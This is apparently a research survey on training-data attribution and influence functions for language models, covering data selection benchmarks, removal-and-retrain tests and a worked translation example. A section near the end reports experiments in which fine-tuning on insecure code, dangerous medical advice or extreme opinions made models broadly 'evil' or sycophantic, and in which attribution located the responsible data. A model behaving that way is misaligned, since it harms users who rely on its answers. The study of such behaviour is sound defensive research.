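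BIDS selects A first, which makes the selection's average 1.10 for knowledge and −1.70 for instructions. B exceeds the instruction average by 1.98, D by 2.27 and C by 2.55, so BIDS selects C next.

With 10% of the pool, ranking by the highest score on any query gave an average of 45.0 over the seven benchmarks. Normalisation raised it to 45.6, and selecting one example at a time raised it to 46.0.

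Training for four epochs on the 15% of the pool selected by BIDS gave an average score of 47.1, compared with 46.9 for one epoch on the whole pool and 46.7 for four. This advantage comes entirely from IFEval, where BIDS scored 23.4 and the whole pool at most 17.9. On the other six benchmarks, BIDS averaged 51.0, while the whole pool averaged 51.8 after one epoch and 51.5 after four. Selection improved the balance between tasks but somewhat reduced reasoning performance.

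Hidden states had their own bias. They chose data that helped programming and hurt maths, so normalisation might be useful for similarity methods too.

### How the ranking of methods changes in DATE-LM

DATE-LM, the benchmark from Jiao and colleagues, tests the same methods in three applications. It also includes baselines that do no attribution, such as BM25, hidden-state similarity and, for toxicity, ready-made safety classifiers.

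For **data selection**, they chose instruction data from Tulu 3 for one target task at a time and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The toxicity filtering test had fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe responses to harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, and a random ranking would get less than 0.01.

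The fact attribution task was to find the training examples that support a fact. In older tests, BM25 could do this by matching names, so Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting examples with plausible wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. A method's score is the share of supporting examples in its top 50.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Toxicity | Toxicity with distractors | Facts |
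|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | | | |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | | | 0.313 |
| Hidden states | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | | | |
| Gradient dot product | | | | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

BM25 was best on GSM8K and worst on BBH. LESS did better than the gradient cosine on MMLU, GSM8K and toxicity, but worse on BBH, toxicity with distractors and facts. Many of the differences in data selection are small, given that three random samples scored between 59.4 and 60.9 on MMLU. RDS+ is the only method clearly above that range, and it uses about half the compute of LESS.

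Distractors lowered the scores of every attribution method. Without them, the hidden-state method found the unsafe examples almost perfectly and beat the best classifier, Wildguard, which scored 0.827. With distractors, the hidden-state method fell to 0.585, while Wildguard scored 0.817. Similarity scores can easily fail to distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. The gradient-based scores dropped as well, although gradients should separate the two better.

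Jiao and colleagues report that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines on facts, but the claim fits Pythia-1B better than this model. For this model, the gradient cosine and hidden states are practically tied, and the plain dot product is worse than BM25. LESS comes first on another measure, which depends only on how high the first supporting example ranks. For Pythia-1B, every gradient-based method found between 46% and 50% of the supporting examples, compared with 38% for hidden states and 31% for BM25.

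Several studies include maths problems, so their results help check whether the task alone determines the best method. Selecting data by hidden states worked best on GSM8K for Nayak and colleagues but made no clear difference for Jiao and colleagues. When Dai and colleagues used hidden states to select 5% of the pool, the score on GSM-Plus was 34.5, seven points below random selection. One explanation for the good results, from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, is that similarity does well on GSM8K when the pool contains nearly identical problems. Dai and colleagues chose data for seven benchmarks together, so programming examples may have taken the place of maths examples that were needed.

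### Choosing data for one task and testing another

Gradients can be used to predict roughly how much data selected for one task should help another. Suppose the average query gradients for entailment and translation have the same length and a cosine of 0.2. If the examples chosen for entailment have a cosine of 0.3 with the entailment gradient, and the rest of their gradients is unrelated to translation, their average cosine with the translation gradient is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. For a small training step, they should help translation a fifth as much as entailment. If the cosine between the tasks were negative, the same data would hurt translation. This prediction is derived rather than measured, but anyone with stored gradients could check the cosine before training.

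*In2Core* (2024) contains the closest test of transfer from generation to understanding. It uses DataInf to choose 25,000 of 50,000 chatbot conversations by their estimated effect on other conversations. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tuned on this half answered 30% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 32% when tuned on all the conversations and 25% expected from guessing. The MMLU test did not include a model tuned on a random half, so the small loss may just mean that any half of the conversations is enough.

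On conversations, the chosen half gave lower perplexity than a random half. The paper's text states that it also beat the full set, but a figure caption states that it did worse. Examples with scores near zero did about as badly as those marked harmful, the reverse of what Kocijan and Bowman found for the middle of their ranking. Most conversations had helpful scores, so those near zero were close to the bottom of the ranking.

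*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* reports results for RDS+, which selects training examples by their similarity to a set of queries. When RDS+ chose 326,000 examples for several tasks together, the average score over seven tests was 50.9. The average fell to 47.8 when the queries came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 50.4, but the score on one test rose from 45.6 to 59.4 and the score on another fell from 89.0 to 81.3. Data selected using general requests can therefore help many tasks on average and still serve some of them badly.

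Jiao and colleagues tested a similar kind of transfer in pretraining. They scored web pages for LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, and continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on the selected pages for 200 steps. They then measured its average accuracy on seven other tasks:

| Selection of web pages | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 |
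| Hidden states | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES (a small model that predicts influence) | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 |

Pages chosen for LAMBADA helped the other tasks by up to one point at the earlier checkpoint and less than half a point at the later one. These gains may be slightly too high, because Jiao and colleagues tried several amounts of randomness in the selection and report the best result for each method. The classifier did as well or better without using LAMBADA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better-written or more informative pages, which would help with most tasks regardless of which one was used to score them.

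## What an attribution can support as an explanation

Someone who asks why a model gave a certain answer usually gets a short list of the training examples with the highest influence estimates. The list seems to explain the answer, but "the model said this because of these examples" can mean at least three things:

- Removal: without these examples in the training data, the model would have answered differently.
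- Content: the examples contain whatever needs explaining, such as a false fact or a grammatical construction.
- Main cause: the examples account for most of the model's tendency to give this answer.

Supporting a removal claim requires retraining the model without the examples, comparing it with models retrained without a random set of the same size, and repeating both with several seeds. A claim about the examples' content can be checked without training, by defining the property before looking at the list and then counting how much more often it occurs there than in the data as a whole. A main-cause claim also requires measuring the whole effect, for instance by retraining without every example that has the property, so that the list's share of it can be calculated.

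An attribution can pass the content test even when removing the examples it lists wouldn't change the model's answer. Suppose 50 training examples state the year a bridge opened, and a model needs only five of them to learn it. A list of ten of these examples passes the test because all ten state the year, but removing them leaves 40, so the answer doesn't change. Conversely, removing a few hundred entailment examples with the answer "yes" could change a model's answer from "yes" to "no" on a question that none of them resembles.

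### Early tests on BERT

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) made an early case for using influence functions to explain language models. They fine-tuned the last four of BERT's 12 layers on 10,000 examples from SST-2 and, separately, on 10,000 from MNLI. The queries were 50 film reviews and 30 entailment questions from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. They computed influence on the answer the model gave, right or wrong, because that was the answer they needed to explain.

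For each query, they removed 1,000 training examples, retrained with five seeds and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, in percentage points:

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the answer | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most opposed to it | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
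| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

The supportive examples clearly mattered on both tasks. This is good evidence for a weak form of the removal claim, in which confidence falls but the answer may stay the same. However, the evidence applies to groups of 1,000 examples, not to the handful that a person would read. It also doesn't show that the supportive examples were the main cause. If the model started with 95% confidence on an entailment question, it would still have about 83% after losing a tenth of its training data.

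Han and colleagues also compared influential examples with saliency maps, which mark the words in the query that most affect the prediction. They deleted one word from each query and checked how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same:

| Word deleted | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Most in favour of the answer | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middling | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most against the answer | 75.6% | 33.0% |

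On sentiment, saliency maps and influence estimates agreed. Deleting the word that most favoured the answer changed the list of influential examples most, and training examples containing that word tended to have high influence. On entailment, both patterns were reversed. Han and colleagues argue that influential examples may suit entailment better, because the answer depends on how several words relate and a saliency map scores each word separately. That is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Translation also depends on many words, so it might behave like entailment, but they tested no generation task.

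The lists for entailment were often puzzling at first. One query asked whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most supportive examples were about other topics, but the two sentences in each shared most of their words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". The model may therefore have relied on word overlap instead of the grammar of the passive.

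To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the word overlap of the training examples as a function of their influence. A positive quadratic coefficient means that overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for HANS queries and 0.00065 for ordinary MNLI queries, so overlap seemed to matter much more for HANS. But the HANS average was 0.0033 whether the model answered "entailment" or not, so the coefficient can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

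Han and colleagues call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model relied on overlap. The missing test is to retrain the model without the high-overlap examples and see whether its answers change.

### Removing a grammatical construction or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues did carry out this kind of retraining, although for pretraining data. Their procedure has three steps:

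1. Find all the training sentences with a certain property and remove them.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. For each of these items, rank about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the full model, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They tested four grammatical constructions, each with pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence:

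- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar
- quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")

A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, it must rank the right answer above all the alternatives in three phrasings.

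The models were GPT-2 architectures with 125 or 356 million parameters, trained from scratch. These are the results for the largest training sets, 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus (a collection of openly licensed text) and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

| Property | Test items | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Right only with full data | Right only with filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
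| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| "Anymore" and similar | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| "There are" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Question word order | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Removing the relevant sentences hurt performance on every property, but the last column shows that some individual answers improved. The filtered model got 158 Wikipedia facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of these by the loss of competing answers. For example, with most mentions of Warsaw gone, the model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

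Chance is another likely reason, since each model was trained once and the data was shuffled differently for the two. If all 158 changes in the other direction were due to chance, and chance worked equally in both directions, about 60% of the 261 lost facts would have been lost by chance too. For "anymore" and "there are", where only one item changed in the other direction, the losses are much less likely to be due to chance.

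The next table shows the average share of the Common Corpus model's top ten sentences that had the property. GradSim compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity, while TrackStar and K-FAC also correct for curvature.

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| "Anymore" and similar | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
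| Question word order | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

For facts, TrackStar had the best results, with 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC was close behind, and GradSim was generally the weakest of the three.

BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, matched the best influence method on question word order, and did worse on everything else. Its perfect score was almost guaranteed because Sindlinger and colleagues selected the reflexive sentences by searching for words such as "himself", and BM25 also searches for words. A method with no access to the model can therefore pass a content test without providing any evidence of influence.

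Recovery also depended on scale. If the published counts for K-FAC cover the top ten sentences for every test item, the share of those sentences with a reflexive fell from about 73% with 68 million training tokens to 44% with 5.6 billion. For "there are", the share rose from 67% to 77%. The larger models may have learned reflexives from a wider range of sentences, but the choice of test items also matters. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for sentence length, fewer reflexive items qualified, and K-FAC's recovery on them was 46.2% instead of 30.3%.

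### Comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one

These recovery rates come from a contrastive query, which subtracts a training sentence's influence on the incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. Influence that the two test sentences share cancels out. Here is an invented example:

| Training sentence | Influence on "The boy hurt himself" | Influence on "The boy hurt herself" | Difference |
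|---|---|---|---|
| The boy fell and hurt his leg. | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| He taught himself to swim. | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When training examples are ranked by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the example about the injured boy comes first. Subtracting their influence on the incorrect sentence moves the example with the reflexive to the top, and the reflexive is what the query was meant to explain.

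In the experiments, the contrast greatly improved recovery for reflexives and words such as "anymore". For "there are", question word order and facts, the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings. With BM25, however, the contrast made facts harder to find. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels out "Paris", so any sentence that mentions France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France.

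A contrast also requires someone to supply the alternative answer. This is easy for a yes-or-no question, but for a translation, the part of the output that the list explains depends on which alternative they choose.

### What the other sentences were

Most of the grammar sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronouns go with "boy". For Wikipedia facts, however, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

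Some of these apparent misses could be correct attributions. For rarer entities, the filter had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, which may be part of why the model lost the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain the model with only the top-ranked sentences removed, so the experiment can't separate real influence from error here.

The labels are imperfect too. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question word order found only 62% of the sentences it should have, and 62% of those it selected were correct matches.

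These tests bear only indirectly on instruction tuning. Pretraining data contain many more ways to learn the same thing than a few thousand tuning examples do, which probably makes recovery harder in pretraining. The tests also compare the probabilities a model assigns to given texts, so they don't cover free generation.

### Asking about a concept instead of a text

A contrastive query narrows the question to the difference between two texts. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead replace the query's loss with a measure of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction v in the space of hidden states at one layer. If a(q) is the hidden state for the query, the strength of the concept is

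f(q) = v · a(q)

For a state of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), for example, the strength is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The influence function then uses the gradient of f where it would normally use the gradient of the query's loss:

influence of z on the concept = −∇f(q) · H⁻¹ g_z

A positive value means that training on z strengthens the concept. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) Measuring influence on a concept could be particularly useful for generation, because the loss on a long answer depends on every word, including many unrelated to the behaviour in question.

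Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths solutions. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

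Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered these scores in every setting. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10–20% of examples could make the model considerably worse than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the "evil" score was about 1% after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected subset.

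These results support the removal claim as applied to groups of examples and a general tendency. They also show that a small part of the data can be enough to produce the behaviour, which comes closer to supporting a main-cause claim than most evidence in this field does. They don't show which examples led to a particular answer.

Two faster methods avoid parameter gradients. Projection Difference generates the model's own answer to each training prompt and measures how much more strongly the training answer expresses the concept. Vector Filter measures only how strongly the training answer expresses the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. At these rates, a million examples would take about 13.5 days, 39 hours and 16 hours, respectively.

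The fast methods did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinions did. For the "evil" trait, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data. It only measures how evil the text looks, and an answer with a wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the method has little basis for flagging it, even if training on that answer makes the model worse.

The order was different on real data. Tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Tuning it on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the "evil" score to only 0.8. Part of this difference may come from training on less data, since "evil" scores generally rose with the amount of data.

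### Noise in retraining and effects of groups

The number of seeds a removal test needs depends on how small an effect it has to detect. If the result of a single run has a standard deviation of σ and each version of the data gets k runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). Suppose σ is 3 points of model confidence and removing the examples lowers confidence by 2 points. For the effect to be twice its standard error, each version needs 18 runs. For an effect of 4 points, five runs per version would be enough.

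On entailment, Han and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the effect of removing the most opposed examples from that of removing random ones, even with five seeds and groups of 1,000 examples. Removing only ten examples in the same test would probably show no clear effect, even if the influence estimates were right.

Removing a larger group of training examples makes the effect easier to detect but harder to divide among the examples. If two examples contain the same fact, removing one at a time gives neither any credit, because the model can still learn the fact from the other. If the model needs two different examples to learn something, removing either one prevents the learning, so each seems to deserve all the credit. In such cases, there may be no correct answer to how much one example contributed.

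Repetition is common in real data. Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences from their sample of Common Corpus, which cut it from 341 million sentences to 163 million.

### Compute, storage and access

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 examples for a single query. Retraining takes much longer. Testing four kinds of removal for each of 50 film reviews, with five seeds for each combination, requires 1,000 runs.

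Storage also limits what a list can include. The larger model in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues has 356 million parameters, so at two bytes per number, full gradients for 5 million sentences would take about 3,600 terabytes. Compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers reduces this to about 4 terabytes. Even with compression, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked only a sample. For grammar, the sample contained 3.4% of the Common Corpus training sentences, so it probably missed the most influential sentence in the corpus.

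Outsiders often have no access to the weights at all. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a substitute model trained on the same data could stand in for the original. They used TRAK and measured how well its scores predicted the results of retraining the original model on different subsets:

| Original model | Substitute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 (two thirds of the size) | 0.165 |
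| GPT-2 | Small GPT-2 (3% of the size) | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Deeper ResNet-9 | 0.277 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 0.099 |

Using a substitute model with a similar architecture lowers the correlation only slightly, but the correlation is weak to begin with, at 0.169. Training the substitute to imitate the original's outputs hardly helped. All these tests also assume access to the training data, since there are no examples to score without it.

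Another result makes it harder to use such scores as explanations. TRAK scores computed from GPT-2 before fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model. The scores therefore predicted the effect of the data about equally well without any information about what the fine-tuned model had learned. They may be useful for choosing data, but they are weak evidence about why a particular trained model gave a particular answer.

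### What the model knew before tuning

Attribution over tuning data can credit only tuning data, so some tuning example will rank first even if the model could already give the answer. When Xia and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on their whole pool, its MMLU score was 26.6 points above guessing, and tuning accounted for only 6 of those points. The main cause of a typical correct answer on that test is therefore probably in the pretraining data.

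*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended influence functions back to pretraining. In the simpler version, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained parameters W fixed and trains only some new ones, Θ. A pretraining example then affects the model's answer to a query directly, by changing W, and indirectly, because fine-tuning with a different W leads to a different Θ. The formula adds the two effects. LoRA fits this version well, with the original weights as W and the small added matrices as Θ.

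The calculation is harder when fine-tuning also updates W. If the tuning loss had a single lowest point, training would end there from any starting point, and pretraining would have no influence. Real models stay near their starting point, and Chen and colleagues represent this by adding to the tuning loss a penalty of α times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters.

For a single parameter, if the tuning loss has curvature c, the share of a pretraining change that remains after fine-tuning is 2α / (c + 2α). With α = 0.01, this is about 2% when the curvature is 1 and 100% where the loss is flat. Pretraining thus keeps its influence mainly in directions that the tuning data don't constrain. But the result also depends on α, which the researcher chooses, and doubling α nearly doubles the 2% figure.

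Chen and colleagues report that their estimates correlated well with the actual effects of changing the pretraining data. They also found that pretraining influence depended strongly on the similarity of the two tasks and the amount of tuning data. The main obstacle to using the method on current language models is that it needs the pretraining data and the curvature of the pretraining loss.

### Whether the lists help people

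An accurate list of influential examples could still be useless to its reader. Han and colleagues left open how people interpret such examples and whether seeing them creates trust in a model, and none of the experiments above measured either. Trust would be a poor measure because a convincing list of irrelevant examples could also increase it. A better test would be to have people predict the model's answers to new questions after seeing either the influential examples or random ones with the same labels.

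Kowal and colleagues warn that people who look through top-ranked examples for a pattern can miss patterns, disagree with each other or find what they expected. They instead group the training data automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal states into features that people can often name. For an answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions gave the highest influence to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second set looks more relevant, but this is one example, and judging relevance by eye is open to some of the same errors.

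### Checking one attribution

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an instruction-tuned model translates "Die Brücke ist seit Montag wieder offen" as "The bridge has been closed again since Monday". Of the 20,000 tuning examples, 60 wrongly translate "offen" as "closed". Did those 60 examples cause the mistake?

1. Define what needs explaining. Here it is the log-odds of "closed" over "open" at that point in the translation, ln(P(closed) / P(open)). A value above zero means that the model prefers the wrong word.
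2. Rank the tuning examples with two methods from different families, such as a gradient-based method and hidden-state similarity, since methods from one family may share a bias. Use the contrast between "closed" and "open" for the gradients. Keep the top 20 from each.
3. Count the faulty translations in each list. Say there are 16 in the gradient list and 17 in the similarity list. Both are far above the 0.3% in the data as a whole, so both lists pass the content test.
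4. Retrain without each list, without all 60 faulty examples, and without random translation examples of similar length. Use the same five seeds each time.

| Examples removed | Average log-odds of "closed" |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| 20 random | 1.15 |
| 20 from the similarity list | 1.05 |
| 20 from the gradient list | 0.70 |
| 60 random | 1.10 |
| All 60 faulty | −0.60 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.13. Removing the similarity list lowered the log-odds by 0.10 more than removing random examples, which could easily be chance. Removing the gradient list lowered them by 0.45, a clear effect, but "closed" was still the more probable translation. Removing all 60 faulty examples lowered them by 1.70 and corrected the translation.

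The gradient list therefore contains examples that contributed to the mistake, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the faulty data's effect. It took 30 training runs to establish that the faulty examples as a group caused the mistake.

The same check works for an entailment question, using the log-odds of "yes" over "no" as the measure. The random examples then need the same mix of labels as the list, because removing 20 "yes" examples can push the model towards "no" regardless of their content. If the model still gives the wrong answer after every relevant tuning example is removed, the next step is to try the query on the model as it was before tuning.
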